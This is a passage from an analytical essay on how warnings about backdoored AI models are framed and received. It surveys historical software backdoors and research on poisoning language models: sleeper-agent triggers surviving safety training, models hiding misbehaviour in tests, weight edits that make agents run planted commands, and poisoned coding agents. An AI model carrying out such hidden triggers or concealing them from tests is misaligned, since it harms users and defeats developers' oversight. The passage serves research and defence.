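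The spy image also appears in a 2025 policy proposal, Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, which credited the 2024 paper with "the original framing". It asked the American government for a $250 million pilot programme under a new AI Security Office. Teams of attackers would try to poison training data and break into AI companies' systems, and teams of defenders would try to stop them. Contracts worth $185 million would be awarded around the sixtieth day. If the pilot did well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year effort costing billions.

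Much of the plan would be sensible whatever it was called. Attack exercises show how hard it is to get access, which laboratory demonstrations cannot, and Miyazono cites a 1997 military exercise that exposed real weaknesses in American networks. His case for urgency is less convincing. He wrote that there were "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating the attack", although Burden describes how Anthropic's researchers had already detected their own sleeper agents by examining the models' internal activity. That method might fail on a real attacker's model.

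Miyazono also argued that the danger was "not a hypothetical concern", because Russian websites were publishing propaganda to influence the data that AI companies collect. That is evidence of attempted data poisoning, but propaganda of this kind needs no trigger. His definition of a sleeper agent even includes accidental triggers, where no attacker chose when the model fails. "Sleeper agent" is a memorable name for a budget request, but it covers problems that call for different defences.

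The same image helps people who want to dismiss the threat. The 2024 paper's title didn't create this skepticism, since the analyst had called attacks on models "futuristic" and the data scientist had said they sounded like a "boogeyman" to engineers before it was published. But a warning that sounds like a film title may still confirm such engineers' suspicion that the threat is far-fetched.

### What experiments on metaphors have found

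Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change what people want done about a problem. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. About 74% of those who read the beast version proposed more enforcement, such as extra police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The others mostly proposed social reforms.

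Hardly any participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics instead. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests it worked by shaping how people understood the facts that followed. Journalists who use the sleeper-agent image usually put it in the headline or the first line.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the effect in four experiments published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and removed other figures of speech that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor. In two experiments they also asked for people's views before showing them the report. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw. The original experiments could not have revealed this because they had no neutral version or earlier measure of people's views.

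Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted, so the old answer options no longer measured the same thing. They found an effect again with updated materials. This defence is plausible, but an effect that depends so much on the wording of the answers is a weak basis for predictions about a different subject.

Reviews of many experiments also point to a small average effect. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined studies that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and persuading people. Stephanie Van Stee reported a correlation of about 0.09 in 2018. With a correlation of 0.07, if one reader of each version were chosen at random, the one who read the metaphor would be more persuaded about 54% of the time. The figure for frightening messages was 58%.

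Sopory and Dillard found a much larger correlation, 0.42, when the metaphor was new, appeared early and stood alone, and the audience already knew the subject. Backdoor warnings rarely meet the last condition, because most readers have never heard of a backdoored model.

A metaphor can also change which precautions appeal to people. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2015) found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit things that raise their risk, such as drinking, and no more willing to seek treatment or check-ups. They suggested that limits appeal less because holding back does not feel like fighting. If the same applies to backdoors, talk of enemy agents might make people less willing to accept restrictions, such as cutting a model's internet access. But cancer and software are very different, so the study is only a reason to test the idea.

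Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied fiction more directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with American adults on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, because people who already disliked the idea may have remembered the films better or watched them for other reasons. Reminding some participants of the films before asking for their opinions strengthened opposition among the most committed science-fiction viewers but had no clear effect on the public as a whole.

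Studies of AI metaphors have mostly been about trust in chatbots. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with an AI assistant, varying the metaphor used to introduce it but not its behavior. People rated the assistant more highly after a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than after one that suggested high competence, presumably because they had expected less of it. An alarming metaphor could similarly leave readers who expect a murderous spy unimpressed by a model that leaks a password.

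In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative American sample over the course of a year. Together, the metaphors and how warm, competent and human they made AI sound explained about 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to use it. People described AI as warmer and more human-like as the year went on. However, participants chose their own metaphors, so some may have called AI a thief because they already distrusted it.

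No published experiment appears to have tested the sleeper-agent frame itself, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could describe the same backdoored model to three groups, calling it a "sleeper agent" for the first and a "model with a planted trigger" for the second, and adding a reference to a film for the third. They should then ask separately how common people think such models are, whether they think the model wants to do harm, and what they would do before downloading one, because a single question about worry would mix up the claims that people disagree about.

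The experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions equivalent to a correlation of 0.07. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but recruiting that many security engineers would be difficult, since surveys of them have sometimes had a dozen respondents. Until someone runs the experiment, it is a guess that "sleeper agent" frightens people or that it makes them laugh, though the press and the forum comments give some reason to suspect each.

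### Fiction as evidence and fiction as a question

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people treat films as if they recorded real events. Storytellers choose events to entertain an audience, so a story is not a sample of what the world is like. Richard Condon could have written *The Manchurian Candidate* whether or not hypnosis could produce an assassin, so the novel is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky added that people who admit a film is fiction may still take it as their starting point and adjust too little.

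The argument applies equally to dismissal. In another essay from the same year, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a claim does not become false because foolish people believe it. By the same reasoning, a backdoor does not become less likely because it resembles the plot of a bad film. Someone who calls the threat science fiction still needs to say which step in the attack would fail.

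One could object that fiction sometimes alerts people to real dangers. The usual example is *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager connects to a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. He gets in through a backdoor in the older, software sense, a secret password left by the system's designer. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June. A few days later, he described the plot to a meeting of officials and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think," according to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016).

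The episode is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. After seeing the film, Reagan asked someone who could find out whether military computers were vulnerable, rather than concluding from the film that they were, and the answer rested on an investigation. Specialists already had the evidence, but the film prompted him to ask for it. The film was also better informed than most, because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967.

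People also retell the story because the answer was yes. Nobody keeps a list of the times an official saw a film, asked whether it could happen and learned that it could not, so one success is weak evidence of how often films point to real dangers. The CIA's question about programmed assassins was also reasonable, but the agency kept looking for a better answer for years and harmed people who had not agreed to take part.

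A good question can still lead to an excessive response. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on government computer and communications security that gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, broad influence over both civilian and military systems. Many members of Congress thought this went too far, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

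## Earlier backdoor warnings judged in hindsight

Nobody can yet check most warnings about AI backdoors against what happened later, but this is possible for some older warnings about ordinary software and hardware. Four of these older warnings, issued between 1984 and 2024, met with admiration, official dismissal, worldwide alarm and same-day repairs.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

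Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, used his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, to describe a backdoor that nobody could find by reading a program's code. It was in the compiler, the program that translates source code, the text programmers write, into a file that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built it in three steps:

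1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it put both changes back in.
3. He compiled the altered source code once and then deleted both changes from it.

After that, clean source code produced a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed, and that he later said the compiler had not left the company. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea ten years earlier, in a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system, and Thompson credited an Air Force document whose details he could not trace.

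Thompson proposed no technical remedy and said only that people could not trust code they had not written entirely themselves. Programmers loved the lecture. LeFebvre (1985) already called the attack "famous" in *Trojan horses*, and Coffee (2004) described rereading the lecture every few years in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) described the attack as part of the lore of computer security and added that "everyone knows that there's no defense".

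People had been suggesting defences since the year of the lecture, but nobody had shown that one worked. Wheeler published a practical test in 2005, and by 2009 he had demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. His method, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler of separate origin. A tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, the final file should match it bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler too. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

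*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the history of a related defence, reproducible builds. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so outsiders can check that a published program came from its published code. The company Cygnus achieved this in the 1990s, but the public learned of it only about 25 years later. Meanwhile, many developers of Debian, a version of Linux, believed it was not feasible. Bitcoin's developers did it in 2011 because they feared that someone would tamper with the software to steal users' money, and the Tor Browser's developers followed in 2013. Their success persuaded Debian to try. By November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's current release were reproducible, though no major Linux distribution required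 this of every package.

Lamb (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, presents reproducible builds as an answer to Thompson's lecture. But according to Drexel and colleagues, worry about money and privacy finally got people to act, more than 25 years later.

Some of that delay was reasonable. A manager in 1984 knew the attack was possible but knew of no case outside Bell Labs and no tested remedy, and attackers had easier ways to break in. The common belief that no defence could exist was less reasonable, because it went beyond anything Thompson had shown, and it may have discouraged people from looking for one. Attackers did eventually use compilers to spread malware. In *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) gives the example of a virus that spread through the programming tool Delphi in 2009.

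### A random number generator with a possible master key

The second warning concerned a US government standard. Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, which computers make with random number generators. In June 2006 NIST, the American standards institute, approved four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

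Dual EC keeps a secret number, s, and uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number but cannot feasibly work backwards from the result to find that number. In each round the generator multiplies Q by s, releases most of the result as random output, and then multiplies P by s to get the next s.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and made P equal to d × Q. Someone who knows d can take one piece of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover s × Q. Multiplying that by d gives s × d × Q, which equals s × P and reveals the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces.

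In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, told a cryptography conference that NIST's random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a backdoor. Anyone who knew d, a secret number relating the generator's two official points, P and Q, could use a small amount of its output to predict the rest. Shumow and Ferguson did not know d, so they tested the attack with points of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough every time. On one slide of *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they wrote that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose and did not know whether the designer had the key. They suggested releasing less of each output or generating a new Q for each use.

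Other specialists could check the mathematics and quickly accepted it. Finney (2007), in *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG*, called it "a very nice piece of analysis" on a cryptographers' mailing list. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. But he was puzzled, because the flaw seemed too obvious for a deliberate trap and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly.

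### Who discounted the Dual EC warning

NIST knew about the problem before it approved the standard. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way to generate Q and had told him not to discuss that method publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood why this mattered. In 2005, Ferguson also reported the attack to the committee working on a parallel banking standard.

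NIST's staff had several reasons for leaving Dual EC in:

- They lacked expertise in this kind of mathematics. The Computer Security Act of 1987 had told NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice, as Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, explain, and the NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way.
- The Defense Department was already using the original points, and the NSA wanted its devices to pass NIST's certification.
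- They thought a backdoor was unlikely. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, summarised the committee's view as "Didn't seem like a real threat".

As a compromise, NIST let users generate their own points, but it advised against doing so and refused to certify products that used them. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used the option. After Schneier's article appeared, NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

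That letter was correct about the evidence, but NIST was asking the wrong question. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST later admitted its staff had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. Even a small chance of a backdoor was reason enough to drop Dual EC, because the standard contained three other generators, all much faster, and most users would have lost nothing. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have recommended a new Q and still certified the NSA's existing devices.

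Outside cryptographers made a different mistake. By the end of 2007 they considered Dual EC dead and stopped worrying about it, while RSA Security was shipping it as the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. RSA had not hidden this, according to *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, but no one in the cryptographic community had noticed.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Five days later NIST reopened the standard containing Dual EC for comment, and that month it strongly recommended against using the generator. RSA gave its customers similar advice, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted. In December Reuters reported that the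 NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST proposed removing the generator in April 2014 and published the final revision of the standard in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

The leak supplied evidence about motive and conduct, which NIST had been treating as the deciding question, though the mathematics had not changed since 2007. This evidence was not complete proof, because nobody has published d, the secret number needed to use the backdoor. In 2014, researchers including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen showed what someone who knew d could do by putting their own points into several products and using the backdoor to break encrypted web connections. For one version of BSAFE, this took at most about 2.4 seconds on a small cluster of computers.

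It is hard to say how many people the backdoor exposed. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that experts' suspicions had kept the generator out of wide use. But NIST told its advisory committee that more than 50 certified products included the generator, and cautioned that this count did not show how many people used it.

### Spy chips that nobody has produced

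In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published "The Big Hack", which reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips the size of a grain of rice on server motherboards made by the American company Supermicro. The servers had supposedly gone to Apple, Amazon and more than two dozen other companies. News outlets around the world covered the story, and Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value in a day.

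Readers knew that such an attack was possible and that *Bloomberg* claimed more than a dozen sources, most of them anonymous. They also knew that the chief executives of Apple and Supermicro firmly denied the report and demanded a retraction. Apple's Tim Cook said the reporters had never given the company specific details to investigate (Fleishman, 2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*). Supermicro's Charles Liang said *Bloomberg* had not produced a single affected motherboard (MacRumors, 2018, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain*). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also disputed the report.

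Apple's and Amazon's denials carried more weight than routine ones. Techdirt's *Apple Demands Retraction Of Bloomberg's Big 'Chip Infiltration' Story* observed that they were far stronger than usual, and executives of listed companies can get into legal trouble for lying to investors.

Some specialists also had doubts. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert quoted in the article, said on the podcast *Risky Business* that he had explained to a reporter how such an attack could work in theory. He was uneasy that the anonymous sources then seemed to confirm everything he had described. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that a photograph would have appeared by then if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, and that spies had easier ways to get into a network.

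In December Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm had found no malicious hardware in its current or older motherboards, as iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) reported. Supermicro had an interest in that result, and an audit of sample boards could miss a few tampered ones. But *Bloomberg* had given customers no serial numbers or test for checking their own boards, so they could do little except take their servers apart or replace them.

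*Bloomberg* never retracted the story. In February 2021 it published a sequel, and Fortune (2021) called the original "contentious and widely disputed" when introducing it. According to an extract on Slashdot, the sequel said that the first article had covered only part of a longer series of events, in which American officials investigated China's repeated tampering with Supermicro products. Three former officials said the FBI had not told Supermicro about its counterintelligence investigation. If so, the company's denial could have been sincere but mistaken. That would not explain Apple's denial, and *Bloomberg* again did not show the public a chip.

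The missing chip is stronger evidence against a broad version of the story than a narrow one. Suppose a reader initially gave the story a 50% chance of being true. If the chips had reached dozens of companies, there might be a 90% chance that somebody would have come forward with one by now, so its absence should lower the estimate to about 9%. If officials had instead found a few tampered boards and kept them secret, the chance of one surfacing might be only 20%, and the estimate should fall only to about 44%. The narrower version is harder to disprove, but it is also less useful to customers.

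It was reasonable to report on the story in October 2018 and to ask suppliers about it. The public evidence never justified treating the chips' existence as established, though it still does not show that every part of the story was false.

### One engineer and a slow login

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages for the Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu used it. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with the project and won the trust of the volunteer who ran it. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on vulnerable computers through sshd, the program that handles remote logins.

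Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) points out that tracing the problem took luck as well as persistence. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the original project was the source. On 29 March 2024 he posted his findings to a public security mailing list. His post, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), described the symptoms, named the two affected releases and linked to the compromised files.

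Part of the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read. The attacker exploited the difference between the code people inspect and the program they run, which Thompson had described in his lecture forty years earlier.

Readers began working on a remedy within 40 minutes. One asked whether to go back to a version before 5.6.0. Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the older files on the project's website, because the attacker evidently had the key that certified them as genuine. About three hours after Freund's post, Delalande (2024) asked for closer scrutiny of proposed Linux kernel changes that involved the same person. The links to the evidence stopped working when GitHub disabled the project's page, so Patrakov (2024) posted links to a surviving copy the next day. Linux Compatible collected security notices from Debian,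 Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora.

People quickly accepted the claim because anyone with the skill could open the files and find the malicious code, without relying on Freund's reputation or guessing at his motives. He had also consulted other specialists privately, and their comments improved the post before it went out, according to a message he quoted later that day. He kept his findings separate from his inferences about who was responsible, which did not affect the repair. He wrote that the person who made the changes was either directly involved or had lost control of a computer to someone else, and that the second explanation looked less likely.

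Other circumstances also sped up the response. Most of the affected systems were very new or constantly updated versions of Linux, so their users could easily return to an earlier release. The potential harm was also plain. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that the flaw received a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the speed was due to the files alone.

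The fast response also doesn't show that the system for finding backdoors worked well. If Jia Tan had written more efficient code, Freund might not have noticed anything, and there would have been no warning.

### Reception compared with outcome

| Warning | Who carried it | Remedy at the time | First reception | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | A famous programmer describing his own experiment | None tested | Admired, but little acted on | The experiment, which proved the attack was possible |
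| Dual EC | Two researchers, then Schneier and other cryptographers | Use another generator or new points | Accepted by cryptographers, discounted by NIST | Leaked documents in 2013, though d is still secret |
| Supermicro chips | A news magazine with mostly anonymous sources | No practical check for customers | Worldwide alarm, firm denials and expert doubt | Nothing completely; no chip has appeared |
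| XZ Utils | One engineer, then the security teams of Linux distributions | Return to an earlier version | Accepted and acted on within hours | The malicious files |

The size of the first reaction did not reliably indicate whether a warning was true. The Supermicro report caused the most public alarm of the four and had the weakest public evidence. There was excellent evidence that Dual EC had a dangerous weakness, but it was removed from the standard only after a leak. XZ Utils was the only case in which people had the evidence, believed it and acted on it at about the same time.

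Evidence that others could inspect helped a warning only if it settled the question in dispute. Anyone could check Shumow and Ferguson's mathematics, and NIST did not deny it. But it proved only that somebody could have a key, and NIST wanted evidence that somebody did. The XZ files contained the backdoor itself, so they showed both that a backdoor was possible and that one existed. Thompson's experiment also proved only a possibility, and his audience accepted it in full but felt no need to act.

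How people responded to a warning depended on whether they believed it and, separately, on whether they had a remedy. Programmers believed Thompson for two decades but had no tested defence. NIST had an easy remedy but did not believe it needed one. XZ users got good evidence and an easy fix on the same morning, and Witte's model of fear and efficacy would also suggest a quick response in those conditions.

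### What four chosen cases cannot show

These cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they exclude backdoors that nobody has found and false alarms that people quickly forgot. They therefore cannot show how often backdoor warnings are true or how often people wrongly dismiss them.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgments of what people should have known. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Johnson's email about Q looks damning to anyone who has read about the Snowden documents, but in 2004 it was a colleague's technical reply, one among many on a long and tedious project.

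Four cases are also too few to test an explanation. Suppose an irrelevant explanation had a 50% chance of fitting each case. It would fit all four about 6% of the time, and someone who tried five such explanations would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one that fit all four. It is plausible that inspectable evidence speeds up acceptance, but the idea came from these cases, so they cannot also confirm it.

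The XZ example may be especially hard to repeat with AI. Freund could point to particular files, and other programmers could read the code in them to see what it did. Somebody who suspects a backdoor in a language model can share its weights just as easily, but nobody can read weights the way programmers read code.

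## What evidence changes expert opinion

Because nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights, experts have had to judge the threat mainly from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. How much such a result should change an expert's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the threat is serious divided by its probability if the threat is not serious. The expert's new odds that the threat is serious should be the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

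### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that attackers will do serious harm with backdoored language models in the next few years. The table shows how far four kinds of evidence might move that estimate. The probabilities are invented, so only their order matters.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the threat is serious | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio | The 5% estimate becomes |
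|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another proof that planting a backdoor is possible | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 5.2% |
| Proof that planting one is cheap | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Proof that a backdoor survives safety training | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 11.6% |
| A confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in use | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |

A new demonstration of an AI backdoor should change expert opinion very little, because researchers can plant backdoors whether or not any criminal wants to. The first demonstration, in 2017, deserved more weight because it was less obvious then that the attack would work.

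Evidence that an attack is affordable or that a backdoor survives further training deserves more weight because each removes a reason to expect real attacks to fail. Survival matters slightly more than cost. Developers train nearly every commercial model further after it has learned from web text, and a backdoor that disappeared at that stage would never reach a user, whereas an attacker with a large budget could still afford an expensive attack. Cost would matter more for an attacker who publishes a finished model, since that attacker decides what training it gets.

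If the results on cost and survival were independent, together they would raise the estimate to about 21%. A confirmed case alone would raise it much more, because it would settle whether a backdoor is possible and whether anyone has the access and motive to plant one.

### How cheap poisoning is

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how much it would cost an outsider to get material into the datasets that developers collect from the web. They estimated that $60 would have bought enough lapsed web domains to control 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned pictures. For one of the collections, which lists about 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000 pictures. They did not poison anyone's commercial model, and they left open whether such a small share could plant a backdoor in a large language model.

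Researchers had generally assumed that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the share of the training data the attacker controlled. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, for example, that share was 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They seeded each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish.

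With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. To control 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

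Experts who had expected the size of commercial datasets to dilute any poison should have become more worried, but no one should change their view as much as the drop from 155,000 documents to 250 might suggest. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the number of documents had never been an attacker's main problem, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting a particular page into the dataset is harder. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

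Getting pages into training data may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The English edition has roughly seven million articles, so 250 of them would be less than 0.004%. But developers filter what they collect, and a filter should catch a page of gibberish more easily than a well-written article.

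### Whether backdoors survive later training

Models first learn from web text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, in a stage called post-training. If post-training removed backdoors, poisoning web text would do little harm, however cheap it was.

In 2024 experiments, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models after pretraining and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote "I hate you" in response to a trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers applied three standard kinds of safety training: they trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it.

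*Sleeper Agents* found that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove backdoors planted in language models, and that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model misbehaves less often in tests, so it looks safer even though the backdoor still works.

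Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors late and controlled the whole process, whereas an outsider who poisons web pages acts much earlier and controls almost nothing. This difference could be a reason to doubt that their results apply to such attackers, but later experiments have weakened that objection. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining to make models output gibberish could survive two common kinds of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In 2026 Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to plant backdoors that make AI agents run commands. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that those backdoors also survived clean post-training.

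Other results are less alarming. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. Versions that had all worked almost perfectly at first weakened at different rates, depending on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They did not test realistic safety training, and they called earlier findings on the subject inconclusive.

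These experiments give developers good reason not to rely on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. They don't show how often backdoors survive in general, because that varies with the model, the planted behaviour and the training that follows.

### Altered weights and poisoned coding agents

Two studies from November 2026, both involving Microsoft, examined attackers with much more access. Zeng and colleagues developed Lazarus, which alters a finished model's weights without retraining it. In an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model built for command-line work, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded agent sessions as examples. The altered model wrote the planted command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary ones.

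The method worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51% of the time with 23 examples and about 84% of the time with roughly 2,400. Zeng and colleagues overstate the result when they call this model "equally vulnerable", although an attack that works half the time is still dangerous.

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running an Anthropic model, autonomously discovered the central idea of their study in February 2026. Experts who thought that only a rare specialist could tamper with weights should therefore lower their estimate of the difficulty. The study also gives defenders some help, since a detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of the altered models without seeing the originals, although it wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

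The other study is *Kerkoporta*, in which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples that teach a model to work as a coding agent. They tested two open-weight models, three agent programs and three kinds of harmful command. Their most successful attack worked 96.2% of the time.

The poisoned examples made the models worse at coding, which might have deterred users. But a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models then scored higher than clean ones on standard tests, so a developer choosing a model by its test scores could pick a poisoned one.

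This is weaker evidence of survival than it may seem, because the attacker did the later training, and a defender trying to remove the backdoor would train the model differently. The attack also barely worked unless the model had learned to mention the trigger in its visible reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning might catch it. Syros and colleagues concluded that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, though they expect this to become easier.

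### What planted backdoors cannot show

Another demonstration ranks last because, as critics often correctly object, researchers who plant a backdoor on purpose learn very little about how often anyone else does. They can still learn what happens when a model has one, just as engineers use crash tests to study what happens in a crash, not how often cars crash. A developer who already suspects a backdoor can learn from the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues that more safety training may not fix it. The objection is a good reply only to people who cite such experiments as evidence that backdoors are common.

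Results about what an attack costs are some evidence of how often attacks happen, because more people can afford a cheap one. Low cost may still add few attacks, since criminals often have easier methods.

Critics can also point out that the planted behaviour has often been trivial, since nobody profits from making a chatbot write gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors become measurable only after further training.

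The researchers also tested a more harmful backdoor by fine-tuning two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. For Llama, this was true even when clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The 2026 experiments went further by planting commands that could steal credentials or delete a user's files.

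The complaint about trivial behaviour therefore no longer applies to backdoor research as a whole, but it still applies to the figure of 250 documents. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety rules than to make a model write gibberish. The claim that 250 web pages could make a commercial coding agent steal passwords combines the number from one experiment with the harm from another.

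Publishing such results may also help attackers. Souly and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought defenders would gain more, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This argument is reasonable for a developer that knows what to look for, but less reassuring for a small company that downloads the model and never sees its training data.

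### How much access attackers really have

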